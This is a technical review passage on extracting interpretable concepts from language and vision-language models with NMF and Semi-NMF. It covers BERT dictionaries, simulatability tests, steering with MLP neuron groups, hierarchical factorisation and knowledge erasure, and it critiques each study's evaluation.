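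Textures and colours call for the most caution, because NMF can find them even in an untrained network. An appendix to *CRAFT* (2022) describes running the whole method on a ResNet50 with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" were mostly groups of crops with similar colours. The authors count this as a successful check, since the trained network's concepts looked very different. It also means that similar-looking crops aren't enough to show that an atom reflects something the network learned. Comparing with random weights takes little compute and is most useful for atoms whose examples share little more than a colour or a texture.

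## Extracting concepts from the hidden states of text and vision-language models

In an image network, each code corresponds to a location in the picture, so a heat map shows roughly what an atom responds to. Codes are harder to trace to specific words in a text model, because attention mixes information from other words into a token's hidden state, and a row that represents a whole sentence has no position. Researchers therefore need an extra step to find which words affect a code, usually removing words and measuring how the code changes.

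Most hidden states contain both positive and negative values, which also rules out plain NMF. One option is to insert a ReLU and retrain the model, but the concepts then describe the altered model. Another is to use Semi-NMF on the original model.

Text models also make it easier to describe an atom in words. A language model's last step multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Multiplying an atom by the same matrix gives the words that the atom makes more likely. One list of words per atom is enough because codes can't be negative, whereas a PCA direction needs a list for each end.

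### Word senses and sentence patterns in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, allowed atoms of either sign. They studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and alternated between codes and dictionary to solve

$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}Z_{ij},\qquad \lVert d_j\rVert\le 1,$$

with λ = 0.27. They call this non-negative sparse coding, but it is Semi-NMF with more atoms than dimensions, so the ℓ₁ penalty largely determines which solution comes out. They also gave frequent words less weight when updating the dictionary, so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate it.

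Yun and colleagues used one dictionary for all the layers because they expected the residual stream to carry patterns from early layers into later ones. To see where an atom matters most, they averaged its 1,000 largest codes in each layer. These averages change smoothly from layer to layer, and atoms whose averages peak in early layers mostly correspond to a particular word.

One early atom responds to "left". In layer 0, its strongest examples mix several senses, including a left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, they all refer to leaving. Yun and colleagues also collected the sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, which is hand-labelled with parts of speech. A logistic regression using only this atom's coefficient in layer 4 identified the verbs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored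 96.3%, and an older tagger 94.1%. The comparison favours the regression, which handled only one word and used an atom chosen for that word. Still, the result is good evidence that layer 4 separates the verb from the other uses almost linearly.

Atoms that peak after layer 6 tend to follow longer patterns. For several of them, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 strongest examples in each layer fit the label:

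| Label | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Measurement converted in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

In layers 4 and 6, brackets and numbers already activate the last of these atoms, even without a unit conversion. The pattern seems to develop from simpler ones.

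Some atoms depend on words far apart. To find those words, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output. They replaced random words with an "unknown" token, recorded the code each time, and regressed the code on which words were still present. A large coefficient means the code depends on that word. One atom responded to phrases that occur more than once, whatever their content. Another responded to the opening of a biography, where the name, date of birth, relatives and career all contributed.

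### Reviews and COCKATIEL

Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU after the first layer of RoBERTa's classification head, a small network with one hidden layer, and fine-tuned the model on reviews. The ReLU made the hidden layer's activations non-negative, so the researchers could apply NMF to them.

They ranked the atoms by total Sobol indices, as CRAFT does. To check the ranking, they deleted atoms in order of importance on ten sets of 10,000 IMDB film reviews. The model's output fell faster than with a random order, and much faster than with the reverse order. This shows that the ranking is informative, but not that it is better than simpler rankings, because a random order is an easy baseline to beat.

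To trace an atom to words, they blank out one word *w* at a time in a text *x* and compute

$$\phi_j(w) = z_j(x) - z_j(x \text{ without } w).$$

A large difference means that atom *j* depends on that word. One can do the same with whole clauses. The formula as printed fits each atom separately instead of solving for all the codes together. For example, take the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) and an input equal to the first. The joint solution gives the second atom a code of 0, but fitting it alone gives 0.8. The formula can therefore attribute the same words to several overlapping atoms.

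They tested the result on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier was trained only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. With 20 atoms, the F1 score averaged 47.0 across the four aspects, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT, a model that produces its own concepts as it classifies. Recall was higher than ConRAT's (58.4 against 39.7), which explains the better F1 score, while precision was slightly lower (40.6 against 43.8). The F1 score ranged from 32.4 for palate to 69.4 for appearance.

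For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues picked the atom with the highest F1 score on the same reviews they used for the comparison, so the scores are somewhat too high. Picking the atoms on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would have fixed this. The test also doesn't measure importance, so an atom could match "aroma" very well but hardly affect the classifier.

### Twenty concepts for one word

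In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Jayneel Parekh and colleagues study models that describe images in words. Their main example, DePALM, has a frozen image encoder, a frozen 32-layer language model (OPT-6.7B), and a small trained connector that turns each image into ten tokens for the language model.

They build a separate dictionary for each target word. For "dog", they keep the images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word. From each image they take one vector, the residual stream in layer 31 at the position where the model first outputs "dog". This gives 3,693 rows of 4,096 numbers. Semi-NMF then finds 20 atoms of length at most 1, with an ℓ₁ penalty on the codes. They write the factorisation as **Z** ≈ **UV**, where **Z** is the activation matrix.

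Each atom is described by the five images with the largest codes and by a list of words. The list comes from multiplying the atom by the unembedding matrix, taking the 15 highest-scoring tokens, and dropping very short words, stop words such as "the", and anything that isn't English. The atoms for "dog" include ones for hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs at play, and dogs with cats.

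To explain a new image, the method takes the vector at the position where the model outputs "dog", computes its codes with the atoms fixed and the same penalty, and displays the concepts with the three largest codes. For one picture, these were long hair, small or puppy-like, and black and white. If the model's caption doesn't mention a dog, there is no vector to decompose, so the dictionary can't explain why the model missed a dog in the image.

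Parekh and colleagues scored the dictionaries on match and overlap. Match is the CLIPScore, which uses a separate network to rate how well the words of an image's top atom fit that image. Overlap is the average share of an atom's words that also appear in another atom. The "longest vectors" baseline uses the rows of *A* with the largest norm as its atoms and assigns each image to the nearest one.

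| Method | Match, "dog" | Match, 30 other nouns | Overlap, "dog" | Overlap, 30 other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.516 | – | – |
| Longest vectors | 0.546 | 0.626 | 0.371 | 0.443 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.631 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.763 | – | – |

Semi-NMF and K-means match images about equally well. In tests on eight words, Semi-NMF did significantly better only for "cat", and K-means only for "cake". Semi-NMF stands out because its concepts have few decoded words in common. Every row comes from a position where the model is about to write "dog", so the K-means centres probably share a large component that decodes into the same words.

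Low overlap is weak evidence on its own, since unrelated lists of random words would also have it. PCA has the lowest overlap and a poor match, but the scoring may have put it at a disadvantage. An image's top atom is the one with the largest code in absolute value, so when a PCA code is strongly negative, the words may describe the opposite end of the direction from the image.

The match scores may also be circular, because DePALM's image encoder is a CLIP model. Parekh and colleagues replaced it with encoders trained in other ways, and the match score for "dog" stayed between 0.60 and 0.61. LLaVA, whose language part had also been trained on images, gave similar results.

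Parekh and colleagues set *k* to 20, generally the smallest number of atoms that removed at least half of the squared error. Unlike R², this measure doesn't subtract the average row first, so R² is probably no higher than about 0.5. Before about layer 20, the atoms' word lists matched their top images no better than random words did, although the images still formed recognisable groups. The word lists come from the unembedding matrix, which is made for the last layer, so an atom from an early layer can be meaningful even if its word list isn't.

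### Predicting a classifier from its concepts

Jourdan and colleagues left open whether their concepts help anyone predict what the classifier will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of a human reader. This simulator is given a task description and the important concepts for each class, each shown as the five words that activate it most. In most versions it is also given 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which come without any explanation. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gives the true label would score only about 50%.

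The classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. NMF ranked first overall, ahead of sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. NMF could run only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 fine-tuned with an added ReLU. Presenting single neurons as concepts ranked first and NMF second on this version of DistilBERT, and the order was reversed on T5. Some of NMF's success may therefore come from the ReLU, which makes the neurons non-negative too. The sparse autoencoders lacked recent improvements, so their rank is probably too low.

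Explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator was given the real class names, apparently because it just classified the texts itself. They helped only when neutral labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ready-made classifiers and several newer simulators. They used Semi-NMF because the activations had both positive and negative values. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, with sparse autoencoders, Semi-NMF and ICA at the top and PCA and SVD near the bottom. But a simulator that saw only the class names, with no examples or concepts, already agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Even if it matched all the classifier's correct answers, which made up 50% of the texts, it must also have repeated at least 40% of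 the classifier's mistakes. Agreement on mistakes therefore doesn't show that a simulator has learned anything from the explanations.

The quality of the concepts also had little effect on the score. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, the autoencoder's concept for dentists included "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the SVD's was about professors and faculty and counted as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods scored 0.712.

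Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose concepts are simply the class names, which lets the simulator match "Class_0" to "surgeon". This baseline beat every real method, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. NMF's first place in 2025 relied on tests with hidden names, so it may partly reflect how clearly NMF's words identify the classes. This might also explain why plain lists of top words scored higher than labels written by a language model in five of six versions of the test.

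A better test would include this baseline and use tasks the simulator can't easily solve alone. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The 2026 simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might make more use of the concepts. Nobody has checked whether human readers would produce the same ranking.

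### Labels based on top examples

A label that fits the top examples can still describe the wrong property. Yun and colleagues label one BERT atom as the noun "light", meaning what makes things visible. Its strongest examples include a light-brown car, a light industrial building and pirates shown in a sympathetic light, so the atom seems to activate on the word in several senses.

Changing a sentence one element at a time is more informative. Yun and colleagues did this for an atom they had labelled "consecutive adjectives", starting from a review that calls an album's songs exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and silly:

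| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Only "thrilling" and "silly" left | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by "unknown" | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence from a game description | 0.0 |

They conclude that the code is higher the more closely a sentence follows the pattern. But the atom may respond mainly to critics' opinions, which would fit the numbers at least as well. A full list of neutral adjectives gets a lower code than a sentence with just two opinionated ones, and most of the top examples come from reviews. Testing a list of adjectives in a technical text and a harsh review without lists would help decide between the two labels.

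Top examples are also a poor guide to what weaker codes represent. Parekh and colleagues marked about 160 test images by hand and looked at those whose code was more than half of the atom's maximum. The share of these images that showed the expected concept was 100% for the hot-dog atom, 93% for black dogs, 76% for brown dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog atom also responded to toy dogs, which were already visible among its top images. The brown-dog atom sometimes responded to dark dogs, which could not be predicted from its top images or its words.

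These percentages measure how often a high code is correct, but not how many brown dogs the atom misses. Counting the misses requires choosing examples by their content instead of their codes, as in the test of "left" on the Brown corpus.

Top examples also don't show that the model uses an atom. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, and the captioning dictionaries illustrate why. Their rows come from the last layer before the unembedding, at a position where the model wrote "dog" every time. An atom for black dogs may raise the score of "black" there, but the model still wrote "dog", and no later layer processes that vector. Testing whether the model uses the dog's colour in the rest of the caption would require removing the atom in an earlier layer and generating the caption again.

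## Extracting neuron groups from the MLP layers of language models

The captioning atoms came from the model's last layers, which left little later computation for testing whether the model used them. Atoms over MLP neurons are easier to test, because the layer's weights determine what each atom adds to the residual stream. A researcher can add more of an atom and observe the output, or edit the weights to remove it. Shafran and colleagues took the first approach, using atoms found with Semi-NMF. They posted the work in June 2025 as *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and later retitled it *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

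### From a group of neurons to a direction

The MLP multiplies its activations by the output weights *W<sub>V</sub>* after it has applied the non-linear function, so its output is linear in the activations. If the activation vector *a* is approximately a sum of atoms *d<sub>j</sub>* with codes *z<sub>j</sub>*, then

$$W_V a \;\approx\; \sum_j z_j f_j, \qquad f_j = W_V d_j^{\top}.$$

Each atom therefore has a fixed direction *f<sub>j</sub>* in the residual stream, and its code at a given token is how much of that direction the layer adds. If two neurons have output vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the atom (2, −1) has the direction 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1).

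The entries of a Semi-NMF atom identify the neurons responsible for its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream produces directions without identifying the neurons. However, the factorisation weights errors on all neurons equally, even though an error on a neuron with a longer output vector changes the layer's output more. A good R² for the activations doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction of the layer's output, so it's worth computing the error again after multiplying by *W<sub>V</sub>*.

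Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of each atom's entries because few neurons in an MLP layer are typically active at once. This also makes each atom a group small enough to list, about 143 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Sparsity probably helps with identifiability too, because most ways of mixing sparse atoms would fill in their zeros, but Shafran and colleagues don't prove that the solution is unique.

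The limit is quite strict, because 100 atoms of 143 neurons each contain 14,300 neurons in total, counting repeats, and the layer has 14,336. Each neuron therefore belongs to about one atom on average. When atoms overlap, more neurons belong to none, and the reconstruction sets their activations to zero.

### Twenty concepts and two hundred sentences

Shafran and colleagues built a small, unusual dataset by drawing 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of autoencoder features, and having GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They recorded the MLP activations at every token in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, and factorised each layer separately with 100, 200, 300 and 400 atoms. If the sentences contain 4,000 tokens in total, the 400-atom dictionaries have one atom for every ten tokens.

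Some atoms responded to concepts outside the 20 chosen ones. One in Llama's first layer responded to the word "resonate" and its variants. Another, in layer 23, responded to historical documentation. Its top contexts mentioned stone carvings, ancient narratives and dusty archives, but had no single word in common.

### Detecting a concept in new sentences

To label an atom, GPT-4o-mini looks for what connects the tokens with the largest codes. It then writes five sentences that express the label and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues take the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token in each sentence, average these maxima over each set, and compute

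$$S = \log\frac{\text{average for the activating sentences}}{\text{average for the neutral sentences}} .$$

More than 75% of the atoms scored above zero across the layers and models that Shafran and colleagues show. An atom with an unrelated label would also do so about half the time, so the average scores are more informative. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the scores use natural logarithms, a typical atom in the first layer was about 20 times as similar to the activating sentences as to the comparison sentences, but only 1.6 times as similar in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because attention has had less opportunity to combine concepts.

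Increasing *k* improved detection in most layers but worsened it in layer 12 of Gemma. Better detection doesn't necessarily mean that the atoms became cleaner, because larger dictionaries tend to have narrower atoms, and a narrow label such as a single word is easier to detect.

The first comparison was with Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, large public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Semi-NMF scored about as well or better, but the data gave it a clear advantage. Its atoms came from sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to exemplify concepts, and the same model wrote the test sentences from nearly the same instructions. The public autoencoders learned from general text, and their labels came from Neuronpedia.

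The two methods also work in spaces of different sizes. Unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.008 in Llama's 14,336-dimensional neuron space and 0.016 in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If similarity to the neutral sentences were no higher than this, the same similarity to the activating sentences would give Semi-NMF a score about 0.6 higher. Real activations aren't random, so the actual bias could be smaller or larger.

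Shafran and colleagues partly answer the objection about data with a second comparison, using autoencoders with 100 latents (the equivalent of atoms) trained on the same sentences and activations. Semi-NMF again detected concepts better. But the small autoencoders trained poorly. With weak regularisation, their features were active on too many tokens, and with strong regularisation, many features never activated. The problem was bad enough in Gemma that the researchers ignored sparsity when choosing among checkpoints.

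They did make a serious effort, training 252 autoencoders and evaluating 2,520 checkpoints. They also acknowledge that further tuning could make small autoencoders more competitive, and that Semi-NMF's scores may be partly due to better labels, because its codes link each atom directly to its inputs. The result is good evidence that Semi-NMF is easier to fit to a few thousand tokens, but much weaker evidence about which method would do better with plenty of data.

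### Steering the model with an atom

The steering test shows whether an atom can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues give the model the prompt "I think that" and amplify the atom's direction or its opposite at seven strengths, each defined by how far it moves the model's output distribution. They generate eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 texts per atom. GPT-4o-mini rates each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on how fluent it is. An atom's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting, so an atom needs high ratings on both to score well.

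Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. Shafran and colleagues attribute this result to unrelated concepts that happen to occur in the sentences about the concept and end up in the difference.

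The absolute scores were modest. The best average in Llama was 0.45 out of 2, in layer 23. That average could arise if slightly under half the atoms scored 1 and the rest scored 0. In the first layer the average was 0.10, mainly because changes at such an early layer disrupted the model's fluency.

Three features of the design limit what these scores show. First, in later layers, the label comes from the words that the atom's direction promotes and suppresses, so the test partly checks whether adding the direction produces the words it promotes. This applies to all the methods and may not bias the ranking. The detection test labels the same atom from its inputs instead, so good scores on both tests don't prove that the atom detects and promotes the same concept. Second, choosing the better of two signs lets an atom succeed through its negated direction, which the factorisation never uses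 because codes can't be negative. Third, the comparison doesn't include random directions, which would also score above zero if one picked the best of 14 settings.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini graded the results, but it also wrote the training and test sentences and labelled the atoms, so any blind spot it has could affect several steps.

Some supervised baselines also turned out to be harder to beat than difference-in-means. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) used a very similar steering test for a method that divides the residual stream into regions. Two supervised approaches, a trained steering method called ReFT-r1 and a sentence in the prompt announcing the topic, outperformed every unsupervised method they tested. Their main comparison did not include Semi-NMF, but its lead over difference-in-means doesn't show that it beats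 supervised steering in general.

### Keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the neurons

Shafran and colleagues repeated both tests on Llama with larger groups:

| Test and layer | 1% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, layer 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| Detection, layer 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Detection, layer 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Detection, layer 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Detection, layer 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
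| Detection, layer 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Steering, layer 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Steering, layer 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Steering, layer 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Steering, layer 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Steering, layer 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The scores vary widely between atoms, with standard deviations of around 0.3 for steering in the middle layers. But the reported scores are averages over probably 100 atoms, so their standard errors are only about a tenth of that. In layer 23, the gap between 0.45 and 0.34 is about two and a half standard errors. Steering scores are also lower at 10% than at 1% in every layer, so the advantage of small groups for steering is probably real. Detection scores show no consistent pattern. Each row may come from a single factorisation per setting, and the standard errors don't include the variation between runs.

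None of these experiments went beyond 400 atoms, and Shafran and colleagues list this as a limitation. It isn't clear whether thousands of Semi-NMF atoms would remain as easy to label and steer. Barez and colleagues say that Semi-NMF is competitive in small-scale evaluations but that large-scale comparisons are limited.

### What the days of the week share

Shafran and colleagues factorised activations on sentences about units of time and compared the strongest neurons of different atoms. The atoms for the seven days of the week shared many of these neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen atoms. The Saturday and Sunday atoms shared more with each other than with the atoms for the other five days.

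They then amplified different groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that". The "core" column of the table is for the neurons common to all seven days. The other columns are for the neurons that only one day's atom uses. Entries are changes in the model's score (logit) for the day named on the left:

| Day scored | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only | Core |
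|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| Tuesday | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Wednesday | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| Thursday | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| Friday | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| Saturday | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
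| Sunday | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Each day's neurons raise that day, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days are negative. Even the Tuesday group is quite specific. It raises "Tuesday" by only 0.5, but it lowers the other days by 2.2 to 3.3, so the odds of "Tuesday" against any of them rise at least 15-fold.

If the effects added up, amplifying the core and the Wednesday group together would raise "Wednesday" by 7.9 and no other day by more than 3.1. The core would make a day of the week likely, and the exclusive neurons would determine which one. This differs a little from the usual picture of a parts-based code because, although the codes are never negative, the Wednesday neurons work largely by cancelling the core's support for the other days.

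The table doesn't show that the core is specific to weekdays, because it lists only days. The core might also raise the logits of month names or common words by 5, and if it raised every word's logit equally, the model's probabilities wouldn't change. A few rows for other words would settle this.

The overlap between the atoms also depends partly on the factorisation. If each day activates the core equally strongly, Semi-NMF can give the core its own atom or copy it into all seven day atoms without changing the reconstruction, just as the torso in the Swimmer images could appear in every limb atom. The days still share these neurons in the activations, but another run could return one weekday atom and seven small corrections.

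### Factorising the dictionary again

To look for such shared structure systematically, Shafran and colleagues factorise the dictionary itself. They split *A* into codes and atoms, then treat the atoms as data and describe them with a smaller number of coarser atoms, and so on:

$$A \approx Z_0 D_0,\quad D_0 \approx Z_1 D_1,\ \dots\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \approx Z_0 Z_1\cdots Z_L D_L .$$

Shafran and colleagues use 400, 200, 100 and 50 atoms at successive levels, then adjust all the levels together by gradient descent. The codes at each level give the links of a tree, and a threshold removes the weak links. In GPT-2 Small, atoms for single days merged into coarser ones such as the weekend and the middle or end of the week, and these merged into "day of the week". Enlarging an autoencoder has the reverse effect, splitting a general feature into several specific ones. Shafran and colleagues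 argue that this splitting may reflect how the network combines neurons, rather than being only a by-product of training autoencoders.

But a recursive factorisation has to merge atoms whatever the data, because each level has fewer atoms than the one before. The published trees are also hand-picked. A more systematic test used 873 sentences about parts and members of 50 everyday things, with 500 atoms at the fine level and 200 at the coarse one. A fine atom counted as a child if it held at least 2.5% of its parent's total weight, where an equal share would be 0.2%. The researchers amplified each atom alone, listed the ten words that each child promoted most, and counted how many were among the 50 words its parent promoted most.

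| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Random atoms | Gemma-2-2B | Random atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the children's words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Average coverage per child | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Difference between the children's words | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The parents' word lists included many of their children's words, while the children's lists hardly overlapped with one another. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP's activation space and not an artefact of the factorisation.

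That conclusion seems too strong. When few children have two parents, the least-squares step makes each parent roughly a weighted average of its children. Because *W<sub>V</sub>* is linear, the parent's direction is the same average of the children's directions. Averaging an atom for cars with an atom for Wednesdays would probably produce a parent that promotes words from both lists, even though the network has no concept that includes both. The baseline in the table pairs real parents with unrelated atoms, so it mainly confirms that the tree's links are correct. A stricter baseline would build artificial parents by averaging random sets of fine atoms.

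### Erasing knowledge by editing a group's weights

If an atom captures the neurons behind a concept, editing those neurons should remove what the model knows about that concept. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried this on 18 topics, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War. For each topic, they took 300 sentences from related Wikipedia pages and 300 from unrelated ones, and applied the same sparse Semi-NMF to every MLP layer of two chat models, with 100 atoms per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 200 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their use of Wikipedia text also shows that the method isn't limited to sentences written by a language model.

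Atoms are selected in two steps. The first step keeps an atom if its average code on tokens that occur only in the topic's sentences is more than twice its average on tokens that occur only in the neutral ones. In the second step, a language model describes what the atom's top tokens have in common without being told the topic, and then decides whether that description fits the topic. The topic is hidden at first because a model told to look for Harry Potter might accept any atom about magic. One accepted atom had the top tokens "Ministry", "Defence", "Sorting", "Order", "Chamber" and "owls".

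They ran the second step on the tokens with the largest codes and again on the words that the atom's output direction promotes. The token lists yielded an average of 28 atoms per topic in Gemma and 90 in Llama, a little over 1% of all atoms. The promoted words yielded 7 in Gemma and 11 in Llama.

To erase an atom, Suslik and colleagues edit both sides of its neurons. Neuron *i* has an input vector *k<sub>i</sub>*, which determines what activates it, and an output vector *v<sub>i</sub>*. Multiplying the atom by the input and output weights gives one direction for each side. With both directions scaled to length one, the edit is

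$$k_i \leftarrow k_i - \delta\,(k_i\cdot \hat f_{\text{in}})\,\hat f_{\text{in}},\qquad
v_i \leftarrow v_i - \delta\,(v_i\cdot \hat f_{\text{out}})\,\hat f_{\text{out}} .$$

At δ = 1, this removes the component along the direction. The experiments also use δ = 4, 7 and 10, which reverse the component. At δ = 4, for example, a neuron that used to write one unit in that direction writes minus three. The edits are therefore often more drastic than "erase" suggests, although they affect fewer than 3% of the neurons in a layer of Gemma and 5% in Llama.

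The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble its representations of the topic, and CRISP fine-tunes it to suppress autoencoder features related to the topic. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Accuracy in per cent | Gemma: topic | Gemma: similar topics | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: topic | Llama: similar topics | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
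| Unedited model | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 48.4 | 43.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| Embedding edits | 49.4 | 86.4 | 53.7 | 45.8 | 85.4 | 63.6 |
| Semi-NMF and embedding edits | 37.7 | 77.8 | 51.0 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 |

Semi-NMF alone removed 61% of Gemma's above-chance knowledge of the topic and 68% of Llama's. It also removed 30% of Gemma's knowledge of similar topics and 26% of Llama's. On these questions it did worse than RMU and CRISP on every measure, though sometimes only slightly.

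When the models had to answer in their own words, Semi-NMF lowered accuracy on the topic from 52.3% to 12.9% in Gemma and from 67.1% to 10.7% in Llama, so the models could still recognise many answers they no longer produced. Some associations survived entirely. After the Harry Potter edit, Gemma still placed Voldemort in the series, though it invented a title for the book.

Embedding edits, the paper's main proposal, change the vectors that represent the model's input tokens. They rely on a different factorisation, whose sparse codes can be positive or negative, so their success isn't evidence for Semi-NMF. But they helped Semi-NMF considerably, especially in Llama.

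The case for Semi-NMF looks better after relearning. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on text about the topic that didn't contain the answers, and tested them again. These are averages over five topics and five random seeds:

| Topic accuracy in per cent | Gemma: edited | Gemma: after relearning | Llama: edited | Llama: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 48.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
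| RMU | 44.8 | 58.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 |
| CRISP | 39.4 | 62.6 | 32.6 | 74.2 |
| Embedding edits | 52.1 | 57.4 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Semi-NMF and embedding edits | 40.1 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |

Semi-NMF removed less knowledge at first, but the models regained only 6 and 9 points, compared with 14 to 45 for the fine-tuning methods. Suslik and colleagues suggest that locating knowledge and editing it directly is inherently more robust than fine-tuning. Alternatively, reversing a direction up to ninefold may do damage that is hard to repair, which would fit the lower MMLU scores. Their controls can't rule this out because they didn't apply equally strong edits to random groups of MLP neurons. They did compare the embedding edits with random changes to the same tokens, which removed much less knowledge.

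### Finding groups by their effect on the output

Steering shows that an atom can influence the output, but not that the model needs that group of neurons in ordinary use. The Semi-NMF objective doesn't measure this either, because Semi-NMF groups neurons that are active together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) instead used gradients to find neurons that affect the prediction. About 100 of them were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

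In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) extended this to ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five neurons per layer with the largest absolute values. They then connected neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons. These groups can span many layers, unlike Semi-NMF atoms.

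They also test the groups more strictly. A group is necessary for a prediction if setting its neurons to zero substantially changes the output distribution. It is sufficient if the output hardly changes when the researchers set all the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except for a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the word after "an" start with a vowel. Setting these neurons to zero shifted the output by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, shifted it by 0.053.

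Groups that passed these tests accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for that of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Many predictions may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the method may miss their groups. The method measures influence only at the last token, so it would overlook a neuron whose effect comes through a later word.

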